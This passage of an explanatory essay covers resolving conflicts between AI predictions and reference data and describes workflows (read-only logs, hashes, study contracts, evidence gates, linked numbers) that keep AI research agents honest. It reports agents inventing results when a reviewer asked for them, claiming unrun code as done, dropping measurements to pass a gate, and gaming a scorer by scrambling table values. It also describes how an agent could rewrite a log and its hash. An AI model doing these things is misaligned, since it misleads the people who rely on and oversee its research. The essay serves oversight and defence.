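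A few such tests can't give a precise error rate. If an AI makes no mistakes in 30 tests, we can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below almost 10%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 tests without a mistake.

A second measurement usually helps more than refining the rates. In the example with the good sensor, the odds are 11 to 1 that the AI is wrong. Suppose the analyst adds a separate thermometer that also fails 1% of the time. If it agrees with the sensor, the odds that the AI is wrong rise above 1,000 to 1. If it agrees with the AI, the odds become at least 9 to 1 that the sensor is wrong. These figures hold only if the two thermometers can't fail for the same reason, such as a fault in a shared cable.

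### A reference database with the wrong boiling points

Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using an AI model to predict boiling points. Its predictions kept differing from the values in a widely used reference database that dates back more than 75 years. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, Pios first assumed the model was wrong, then looked up the original papers and found that the errors were in the database.

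Pios could settle this by checking the papers, because the database was copied from them. This did not require trusting the model, since its predictions only showed which entries to look up.

The model also found a typo in an old research paper and inaccurate measurements from century-old studies that modern reference works had repeated. Checking the source won't reveal a bad measurement, because the source contains the same value. Finding the error requires measuring again, ideally with different equipment.

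Qazinform doesn't report how many times the model disagreed with the database and was wrong, so the case doesn't show how often to trust such a model. But reference works may be fairly unreliable. Chemical Processing's *Double Check Your Physical Properties Data* compared three major references and found that they disagreed on the boiling points of more than half of 73 common chemicals, often by more than rounding could explain. Using predictions to find suspect values is also an established practice. NIST checks experimental boiling points against estimates from several formulas based on a molecule's structure.

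One of these formulas, the Joback method, adds a fixed contribution for each group of atoms. Dodecane, an oily liquid, has two groups worth 23.58 and ten worth 22.88, so the estimate is

198.2 + 2 × 23.58 + 10 × 22.88 = 474 K

The measured value is about 489 K, so even a correct calculation can be 15 degrees off.

General language models may be unable to do the calculation. *Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Cosmetic Chemistry* (2026) tested several on applying the Joback method to five ingredients, including dodecane, and they failed consistently. The test required a one-sentence answer, which left little room for working, and a model that correctly recalled dodecane's measured boiling point of 489 K would have been marked wrong. Even so, a chatbot's objection to a published boiling point should carry less weight than one from a model built and tested for the purpose.

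### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In the best-documented dispute of this kind, which did not involve AI, a careful measurement contradicted a well-supported prediction. OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos that had travelled 730 km through the ground from CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. In September 2011, the team announced that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would. The gap was about six times the stated uncertainty, so chance was not a plausible explanation.

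The OPERA team measured neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light. It didn't discard the result for conflicting with relativity, a theory with a far better record than any language model. Neutrinos from a supernova in 1987 had also matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, although their energy was much lower than that of OPERA's neutrinos. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* recounts that the team published the measurement and asked other physicists to look for the mistake.

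The error could have been in the analysis. The original beam came in pulses lasting 10,500 nanoseconds, so the team had to infer the travel time statistically. CERN therefore sent much shorter pulses, of about 3 nanoseconds, which allowed the team to match each neutrino to its pulse. Twenty neutrinos arrived just as early as before. This ruled out the statistical analysis as the cause, but the clocks could still have been wrong because the repeat used the same timing equipment.

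The OPERA team could not check the equipment fully until the 2011 run was over. In December it measured how long a timing signal took to travel through the 8.3 km optical fibre from the surface to the detector. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) gives the results.

| Measurement | Delay in the fibre (ns) |
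|---|---|
| 2006 | 40,995.5 |
| 2011, as found | 41,068.6 |
| 2011, after reconnecting the cable | 40,994.1 |

Someone had not connected an optical cable properly. Less light got through, so the electronics took longer to register each signal. This made the detector's clock run about 73 nanoseconds late, so neutrinos appeared to arrive early.

This explanation was attractive and incomplete. Subtracting 73 from about 60 made the neutrinos slower than light, as if they were heavy particles. Giacomelli (2013), in *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity*, describes the meeting at which the team discussed this, where a young colleague said "let us hope that there is not a second error". There was one. The detector's main clock ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. It reset every 0.6 seconds, so by the end of each cycle it was ahead by

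0.124 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.6 s = 74 ns

which made some neutrinos appear late. The two faults had partly cancelled each other. With both corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

The team found the cable loose in December 2011 but needed separate evidence that it had been loose in 2009. That evidence came from muons, particles from cosmic rays that occasionally crossed OPERA and then LVD, a neighbouring detector about 160 metres away. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, compared the two detectors' times over several years. The difference jumped by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and returned to normal when the team reconnected the cable, so the fault had affected all the neutrino data.

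ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, had its own timing system. It measured seven neutrinos from the short pulses, and all of them had travelled at the speed of light. Because the timing was independent, these seven measurements were more informative than thousands more from the faulty clocks would have been. By June 2012, four experiments at Gran Sasso had found the same speed.

If the correction had happened to bring the result to zero, it would have been easy to stop at the first fault. An analyst who finds a fault should therefore check that its size and direction account for the whole discrepancy.

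### The ozone readings that nobody threw away

The people who handled NASA's ozone data give a different account from the popular story, in which NASA missed the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica because its computers discarded low readings as impossible. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, repeats the popular story, saying that scientists instructed the computer to ignore values outside the expected range. If that were accurate, it would be a good example of the danger of letting a model overrule the data.

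The statistician Pukelsheim had heard the story but could find nobody with facts to support it, so he asked NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) prints the reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. The software flagged but did not delete readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, because no reliable measurement had ever been that low. In July 1984, while processing the data for the previous October, the team noticed a sudden increase in flags and began to investigate.

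The team compared the satellite's readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station's readings were about 300 units where the satellite's were below 180. The station's values were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, though the values looked normal and the station had long been a reliable reference. Its data for those months were later found to be impossible to correct.

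Several pieces of evidence favoured the satellite. Its readings were normal outside the polar region (RealClimate, 2017), which a general instrument fault would not readily explain. The team also examined the instrument and found no problem. New data from the South Pole settled the question in October 1984 by confirming the satellite's low values. NASA's scientists submitted a summary of their findings to a conference that December, five months before British researchers published the discovery using measurements from their station at Halley Bay.

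The popular version has some basis. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software calculated total ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process values far below that range, so a large share of the Antarctic data failed the quality check until the team extended the profiles. The software's assumptions slowed the discovery, but people were looking at the flagged data within days.

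These accounts come from NASA scientists, who had a reputation to defend, but the station's published retraction and the dated conference summary support their main points. There was an earlier missed chance in October 1983, when a member of the British team wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm low ozone at Halley Bay. That centre didn't handle the satellite data, and there is no record that anyone forwarded the question to the people who did. Nobody processed the October readings until the following June.

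Reputation can mislead an analyst about which source is wrong. In July 1984, someone relying on average error rates would reasonably have believed the trusted South Pole ground station over an ageing satellite instrument, but the station was wrong. The order of inquiry therefore applies to whatever an analyst uses as a check, as well as to the value under suspicion.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

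Tests of AI systems produce many disagreements between a model and a reference answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from physicists, each of which would take a specialist up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, but its initial score was lower because several of its answers differed from the experts'. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case.

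A reference answer is the result of somebody's reasoning, so the rule that recorded data take precedence over interpretation does not apply to it. No measurement could decide these cases, so the experts, who were well qualified, had to redo the calculations. But they started with the answers that Astra had apparently got wrong, so a mistake that Astra and an expert had both made could have stayed in the answer key. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely.

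*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides counts, which the other cases lack. Physicists reviewed 250 questions, drawn from four tests, for which the graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What was wrong | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question or its reference answer | 143 |
| The grading of a correct answer | 95 |
| The model's answer | 12 |

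The model was at fault in fewer than 5% of these disagreements. Many of the grading errors involved no real disagreement. For the tension in a rope around three balls, the model gave P/(3√6) and the key gave √6P/18. These are equal, but the automatic grader compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit. In another of the team's examples, from a fifth test, a question about a magnetic material didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. Both are problems with labels, and asking the second question in the order of inquiry would reveal them before anyone started on the physics.

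Choosing questions on which none of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts was accepted favoured errors in the answer key, because a wrong key makes every attempt fail, whereas the model's own mistakes often affect only some attempts. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the model is wrong in only 5% of its disagreements with a reference. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the four tests, the researchers removed 86 of 202 questions as flawed. The model still got about one in five attempts wrong on the remaining questions.

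### When nothing decides the matter

Sometimes the evidence that would identify the fault no longer exists. One paper in the materials study gives a conductivity at 25 °C in its text, but in its plot the same value appears closer to 30 °C. Without the laboratory's notes, a reader can't tell whether the text or the plot is wrong, and an AI's preference for one of them doesn't help settle the question.

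*ORCHID* has a sensible rule for such values. Its curators corrected an entry only when the printed page made the right value unambiguous. They flagged the others and removed them from the set meant for fitting models, and the published data show which checks and corrections each value has received. The equivalent for the 6.8 °C reading would be to leave it in the log, note the agent's objection, and report the average with it (4.8 °C) and without it (4.4 °C).

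## Workflows that make the record decide

Instructing an agent to respect the original record may not be enough. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that broke an even simpler rule in its instructions, a ban on inventing results.

Their system takes a published machine-learning paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes a new paper about the results. An AI reviewer then comments on the draft. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, the writing agent often made them up, and the review score rose. The researchers then told the agent not to invent data or results, even if the feedback called for an experiment it did not have. It still tended to invent them unless it also received a summary with enough real results, each next to a description of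 its setting.

This reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the researchers compared their three best papers with the code and results, they found several descriptions of experiments that nobody had run, in the supporting analyses where readers are less likely to notice them. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, but many newer models have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues told all nine of their agents to make every number traceable, but eight still wrote papers with numbers that contradicted the evidence.

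Miyai and colleagues had more success when a program, instead of the agent, turned the results of the ablation studies into tables, and copying errors fell sharply. An analyst can apply the same idea to a whole analysis by having software outside the model's control do or check as much of the work as possible.

### Protecting the original

Before the agent sees the data, someone makes the refrigerator's log read-only and records its cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, gives a 64-character code for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a reading from 6.8 to 4.3 gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code, so if the file's code later matches the recorded one, the file has almost certainly not changed.

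A hash reveals when an agent has deleted the 6.8 °C reading from the file. It can't detect a faulty sensor, because the sensor's log will still match its hash. The hash also needs protection, because an agent that can edit both the log and the stored hash can change the reading and calculate a new hash. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) argues more generally that a record may be intact and still be false if an agent can alter observations on their way into it.

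### Fixing the plan

Next, someone writes down the question, the method and the rules for excluding data, and a person approves them before the agent sees any results. This stops an agent from trying one analysis after another until it gets the answer it was told to find, as the two agents in the vitamin D example could have done. It also catches innocent changes. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent may propose adding to an existing model but then replace the model while writing the code. The resulting score is real, but it comes from a different comparison than the one proposed.

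Waks and Glocker call the approved plan a study contract and write it as

C = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, Π)

where Q is the question and how far the claim may extend, D the data, A the conditions to compare, M the measures and decision rules, R the list of expected runs, O the evidence that each claim needs, H the record of who approved the plan, and Π the changes an agent may make without new approval.

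The list of expected runs helps people notice missing results. If the plan calls for 24 runs and 20 succeed, the record has to show what happened to the other four. Someone who sees only the 20 results may find nothing wrong with them. Such a list would also have revealed the four experiments that Claude Fable 5 left out in Lee and colleagues' test.

A reviewer needs the study plan as well as the finished report to tell whether a study is complete. Suppose a report on a refrigerator has no door-sensor data. The study is incomplete if the plan required the sensor, but it may be complete if the plan made the sensor optional. The reviewer would see the same files in either case, so reading the report more carefully wouldn't settle the question.

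A fixed plan can still be bad, and a rigid one would prevent the agent from responding to a surprise. Waks and Glocker therefore fix in advance which changes are permitted, rather than every decision. The refrigerator's plan could let the agent exclude a reading if a maintenance note shows that a technician had the sensor out at the time. For any other exclusion, the agent would need a person's approval or would have to label the new analysis exploratory.

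### Running the analysis and inserting the numbers

In the third step, software outside the model's control runs the analysis and saves the output where the agent can read it but not change it. The Jr. AI Scientist system works partly like this. Its coding agent can edit files but not run them, and a separate program runs each script and records whether a result file appeared. This prevents an agent from passing off code it never ran as a completed analysis, which a GPT-5.6 model did in Rosidi's test.

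The agent still writes the script, which can contain invented data or a hard-coded result. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) adds a detector that checks after each run whether the output came from processing real data. If the detector finds a fabrication, the system must repair the code before it can proceed.

The fourth step is to insert the numbers into the text from the saved files. The simplest method is a template with a gap that a program fills in, such as "The average was ___ °C". Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024) built a more flexible version called data-to-paper, described in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*.

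1. A program attaches a hidden label to every number in the output of the analysis.
2. The language model writes the results section and links each number it uses to a label.
3. For a number that is not in the output, the model writes a formula and an explanation. To report how far the refrigerator warmed, for example, it would write 6.8 − 4.1, and the program would print 2.7.
4. The program checks that every number has a link and that the link leads to the right value.
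5. If a value is missing, the model has to write "[unknown]", and the whole run stops.

A reader of the finished paper can click a number to reach the table it came from, then the output file, then the lines of code that produced it. This prevents copying errors and makes it hard to invent a number. The model could still link 4.8 °C to refrigerator A's average in a sentence about refrigerator B, but anyone who followed the link could see the mistake.

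It also helps to limit which files the writing model can read. *ScientistOne* examines papers by AI Scientist-v2, a Sakana AI system that gives its writing model summaries from every stage of the experiments. Seven of the papers reported scores that a rerun did not reproduce, and in four of them the writing model had taken the score from a different version of the program. One of these papers reported 25.39, but the program submitted with it scored 22.79.

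### Blocking unsupported claims

An evidence gate blocks a claim until a specified record supports it. In *AutoResearch* (2026), the principle behind the gate is that an experiment yields only an observation, which becomes evidence for a claim after an independent check. A result's validity depends on passing this check, regardless of whether the result is positive or negative.

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) uses two gates. Before an experiment runs, an AI agent has to list the files and measurements that would prove success. Three other AI agents have to approve the list, and they reject it if it contains placeholders such as "to be generated". After the experiment, a program looks up the run in MLflow, a common tool for logging machine-learning experiments, and confirms that the run exists, finished and saved the required files. If the list includes required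 measurements, the program also checks that they fall within the agreed ranges.

The gate stops unsupported claims, but it does not check whether the report quotes results correctly. Chen gives the example of a report that claims 94.3% accuracy when the results file contains 76.2%. If the agreed range included 76.2%, the gate would pass the run, and only inserting the number directly from the file would prevent the error.

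EviBound also has a questionable rule that sends results outside the agreed range back for "contract refinement", which could let the agents change the range after seeing the result. Allowing only a person to change the plan would prevent this.

### Involving a person and keeping corrections

Some disagreements can't be resolved automatically, such as when the agent keeps flagging the 6.8 °C reading as wrong. The sixth step is to send these to a person, who should see the readings next to the claim, not just the agent's explanation. The person can note what the readings seem to show before reading the explanation, then check the record, units and instrument, in that order.

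A few brief human comments can make AI-assisted analysis much more reliable. On its own, data-to-paper failed about nine times out of ten at the complex task of comparing several ways to predict how deep to place a breathing tube in a child. When a person added two or three one-sentence comments per run, mostly about the code, all three resulting papers were accurate.

The approval has to come from the person, but an agent can easily write "approved" in a chat window, so Waks and Glocker require approval through a separate channel that confirms the person's identity. They tested this with 14 unauthorized actions. The system refused 11, and the test never reached the other three. No such system can stop a busy person from approving a claim without looking at the data.

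The last step is to add corrections without overwriting anything. If a technician later confirms that the sensor was on the bench at 09:30, the correction becomes a new entry with a time, a name and a reason, and the original 6.8 stays in the record. Anyone can then undo the correction if it emerges that the technician mixed up two refrigerators. Someone's code could still read the old entry and ignore the new one, so each analysis should state which corrections it used.

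### What the tests measured

Five systems apply parts of this workflow, but their developers tested very different things.

| System | What its software enforces | What the developers tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| data-to-paper | A link from each number in the results to the code behind it | Papers written without the links | About 80–90% free of major errors on simple tasks |
| EviBound | A finished run with the required files behind each claim | 8 tasks, once each | No claims without evidence |
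| ScientistOne | A log entry for each number in a paper | 639 numbers in 15 papers | 98.1% matched |
| YouRA | Passing a gate before research moves on | 30 papers | 27 based on real data |
| Study contracts | Agreement between the approved plan and the actual study | 8 planted faults | All 8 caught |

The result for data-to-paper does not measure the effect of its links, because the developers added them later. The links might have made little difference. In ten papers on questions the system chose itself, the tables were already correct, and the two serious errors were a flawed analysis and a misinterpretation of a correct one. A paper with either mistake can still link every number to its code. The system also ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its error rates are no guide to those of current models.

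Chen ran three versions of EviBound with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without gates, all eight tasks ended in claims without evidence. With only the second gate there were two such claims, and with both gates there were none. However, the version without gates did not have to log its work, and the test counted any claim without a log as false, even if it was true. The second gate alone did block both of the claims counted against it, but only after the experiments had run. The zero for both gates is also less surprising because the gates and the test check for the same evidence.

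The first gate clearly saved time. The eight tasks took 28 minutes with only the second gate, 26 with both, and 24 with neither. Eight runs, one per task, are too few to estimate how often the system would fail, because an agent may create the log on one attempt and fail to create it on the next. Chen argues that one run per task is enough because a log either exists or does not.

Google's ScientistOne was tested more broadly. Its developers gave five research systems the same computing problems and the same language model, then audited 15 papers from each. Each system had 12 papers with a repeatable score. Rerunning the submitted code reproduced the reported score for all 12 of ScientistOne's papers, compared with 5 to 11 for the other systems. None of ScientistOne's 337 references was invented, compared with 21% of another system's. Because the model was the same, these differences probably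 come mostly from the workflows. But ScientistOne's developers also designed the audit and one of the competing systems, and they had to adapt all four competitors to the problems.

ScientistOne's numbers match its logs less closely than 98.1% suggests, because the software counts a difference of up to 5% as a match. A reported average of 4.6 °C would match a logged 4.8 °C. A paper with accurate numbers could also still misdescribe its method. One ScientistOne paper described a search guided by a language model, but the submitted code never used one.

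Woo and colleagues compared YouRA with AI Scientist-v2 and MLR-Agent on ten research topics, using three Claude models. They classed 27 of YouRA's 30 papers as based on real data, compared with 17 for AI Scientist-v2 and 11 for MLR-Agent. Using real data more often did not clearly lead to fewer false statements. AI judges flagged fabrications and errors in the papers, and the researchers estimated how many flags were correct from a sample that people checked. They estimated 317 correct flags for YouRA, 298 for AI Scientist-v2 and 429 for MLR-Agent, and the difference between the first two could easily be chance.

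YouRA keeps its hypotheses, results and failures in a permanent file, so that later stages do not depend on the model's memory of a long conversation. Replacing this file with short summaries lowered the papers' average quality scores from 4.2–5.1 out of 10 to 2.9–4.1. Removing YouRA's access to outside tools lowered them by a similar amount. The two systems compared with YouRA did not have the same tools, so part of YouRA's lead may come from the tools rather than the file.

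Waks and Glocker's test was closer to a demonstration. They created eight sound study packages and planted one fault in a copy of each. Their program compared the packages with the approved plans, caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. They also gave the packages, without the complete plans, to 18 AI models. Across 144 reviews of faulty packages, the models flagged a fault 104 times and mostly declined to judge the rest. At least 16 of the 18 caught contradictions within a package, such as two methods with unequal computing budgets, but only one flagged that a required results file was missing.

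The comparison gave the program an advantage by supplying a rule written for the specific fault in each package. The comparison therefore supports the argument that some faults are hard to find without the plan, but it does not show how well the program would find unexpected faults. Much of the design is still a proposal. The part that stops unsupported claims from entering a report is a prototype, and the software enforces only some of the rules for changing a plan.

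None of the five tests covers all seven steps, and none measures whether people who use such a workflow reach more accurate conclusions.

### Rules that already protect original records

Drug companies already work under rules that protect the original record, in clinical trials as well as factories. Inspectors sum them up as ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Each entry should be made at the time of the work and show who made it. The first record has to survive in readable form and match what happened. A longer version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. American rules on electronic records also require a time-stamped history of changes, which must not hide earlier entries.

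These principles apply fairly easily to AI. Suppose a model reads the refrigerator's display from a photograph and enters 6.3 instead of 6.8. The photograph is the original record, so the company has to keep it even if the model is usually accurate. To make the entry attributable, the company would record the model's version and the person responsible for using it.

The W3C's PROV standard, an official recommendation since 2013, also lets software record that a corrected log is a revision of an earlier one. Its use is voluntary, and it doesn't check whether the recorded history is accurate. An agent that writes its own provenance record can list six readings when it used five, so the software that runs the analysis should write the record instead.

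The European Union is still deciding how to apply its manufacturing rules to AI. NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) reports that the EU and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, published three drafts in July 2025. Two revise the existing guidance on documentation and on computer systems (Annex 11), and the third, Annex 22, is new and covers AI. The European Commission's consultation on all three drafts, *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, has closed.

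Under the draft of Annex 22, companies should not use generative AI or language models in critical manufacturing applications. They could use language models for less critical work, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many commenters opposed banning specific technologies and wanted rules based on the risk of each use. The European Medicines Agency is now reconsidering the restriction and scheduled a workshop on it for the summer of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

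The critics have a point, because a model that drafts a report around numbers from a protected file poses less risk than one that decides whether to release a batch. A ban on critical uses would also rule out language models whose claims must all pass an evidence gate. But the tests of these gates are still far too small to show that the gates would make a critical use safe.

Annex 22 was still a draft in August 2026, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026), and Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* also calls it a draft. In November, the PIC/S committee supported setting up an expert group on AI, according to a news item published alongside Pütz's *AI in the GMP Environment*. Until Annex 22 takes effect, companies must still apply Annex 11, which last had a major update in 2011.

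Since July 16, 2026, makers of veterinary medicines have had to follow an EU regulation that makes earlier guidance legally binding and sets requirements for computer systems and data integrity, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 on using AI to support regulatory decisions about drugs. Under the draft, a company would define the question and the AI's role in answering it, plan how to test the model, and document any departures from the plan. The guidance was still a draft in March 2026. That month, the law firm Arnold & Porter argued in *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) that existing manufacturing rules were flexible enough to cover AI. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have also agreed on ten general,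 voluntary principles. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* lists data governance and documentation among them.

The FDA can act without new AI rules. In April 2026 it sent a manufacturer a warning letter with a separate subsection on the inappropriate use of AI, according to Scilife, which sells quality-management software.

### What enforcement costs

Automatic checks take much less time than human review. EviBound's gates and retries added about 8% to the running time of its eight tasks. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of agents to work on theoretical research for a few weeks and estimated that a full review of the output would take months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Sending every claim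 to a person would increase that checking time, so the automatic steps need to settle most of the routine cases.

The storage needed depends on the data. A refrigerator log with a reading every ten minutes has 52,560 readings a year, which take up a few megabytes. Microscope images and the complete logs of a research agent can take up far more, especially if the workflow keeps failed runs. A hash is short regardless of the file's size, but it can't restore a file that someone has deleted to save space.

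Outsiders also need the stored records to check a result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. The developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

False alarms can use up much of the time that automatic checks save. ScientistOne's software rejected 12 of 639 numbers, but only two to four of the 12 were real mistakes. For example, it flagged the "80" in "80GB" because the figure didn't match an unrelated line in the log. Twelve alarms in 15 papers are easy to review, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker failed to certify most of the numbers it examined, and most of those were fine. The contract checker raised no false alarms in eight sound packages, but with so few packages, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%. People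 who see mostly false alarms may start approving everything. One way to limit this risk is to block only the claims that a decision depends on and mark the others as unchecked.

A strict gate can also block good work. EviBound's first gate stopped a chart-export task because the agent had left placeholders in its list of evidence. The version with only the second gate completed the same task and passed the check.

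An agent can also pass a gate by promising less. In another EviBound task, the agent proposed eight measurements, but its code produced only five. After the gate rejected the list, the agent removed the other three and passed. Removing them was honest, but if the question had depended on one of them, the study would have passed without being able to answer it.

A well-recorded experiment can also pass a gate while measuring the wrong thing. In one ScientistOne task, a program had to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of the text it had already processed. Some programs reordered the values differently in different parts of the table and then restored the original column names. This raised the score but left values under the wrong headings. The official scoring program missed the error because it checked only the number of rows and characters.

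Three of the five systems, including ScientistOne, independently submitted programs that used this trick. Only one of the audit's five AI judges flagged ScientistOne's program, so the paper counted as free of violations.

Miyai and colleagues' agent repeatedly made a similar mistake on a task of telling pictures of familiar categories from pictures of unfamiliar ones. By convention, the test program supplied the pictures in batches that each contained only one kind. The agent's method adjusted each picture's score using statistics from its whole batch, so the score partly reflected which kind the batch contained. This advantage would disappear in real use, where familiar and unfamiliar pictures would arrive mixed together. The result would have passed an evidence gate, because the data were original, the runs had finished and the scores were in the files. The researchers caught the mistake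 because they knew how tests in their field work.
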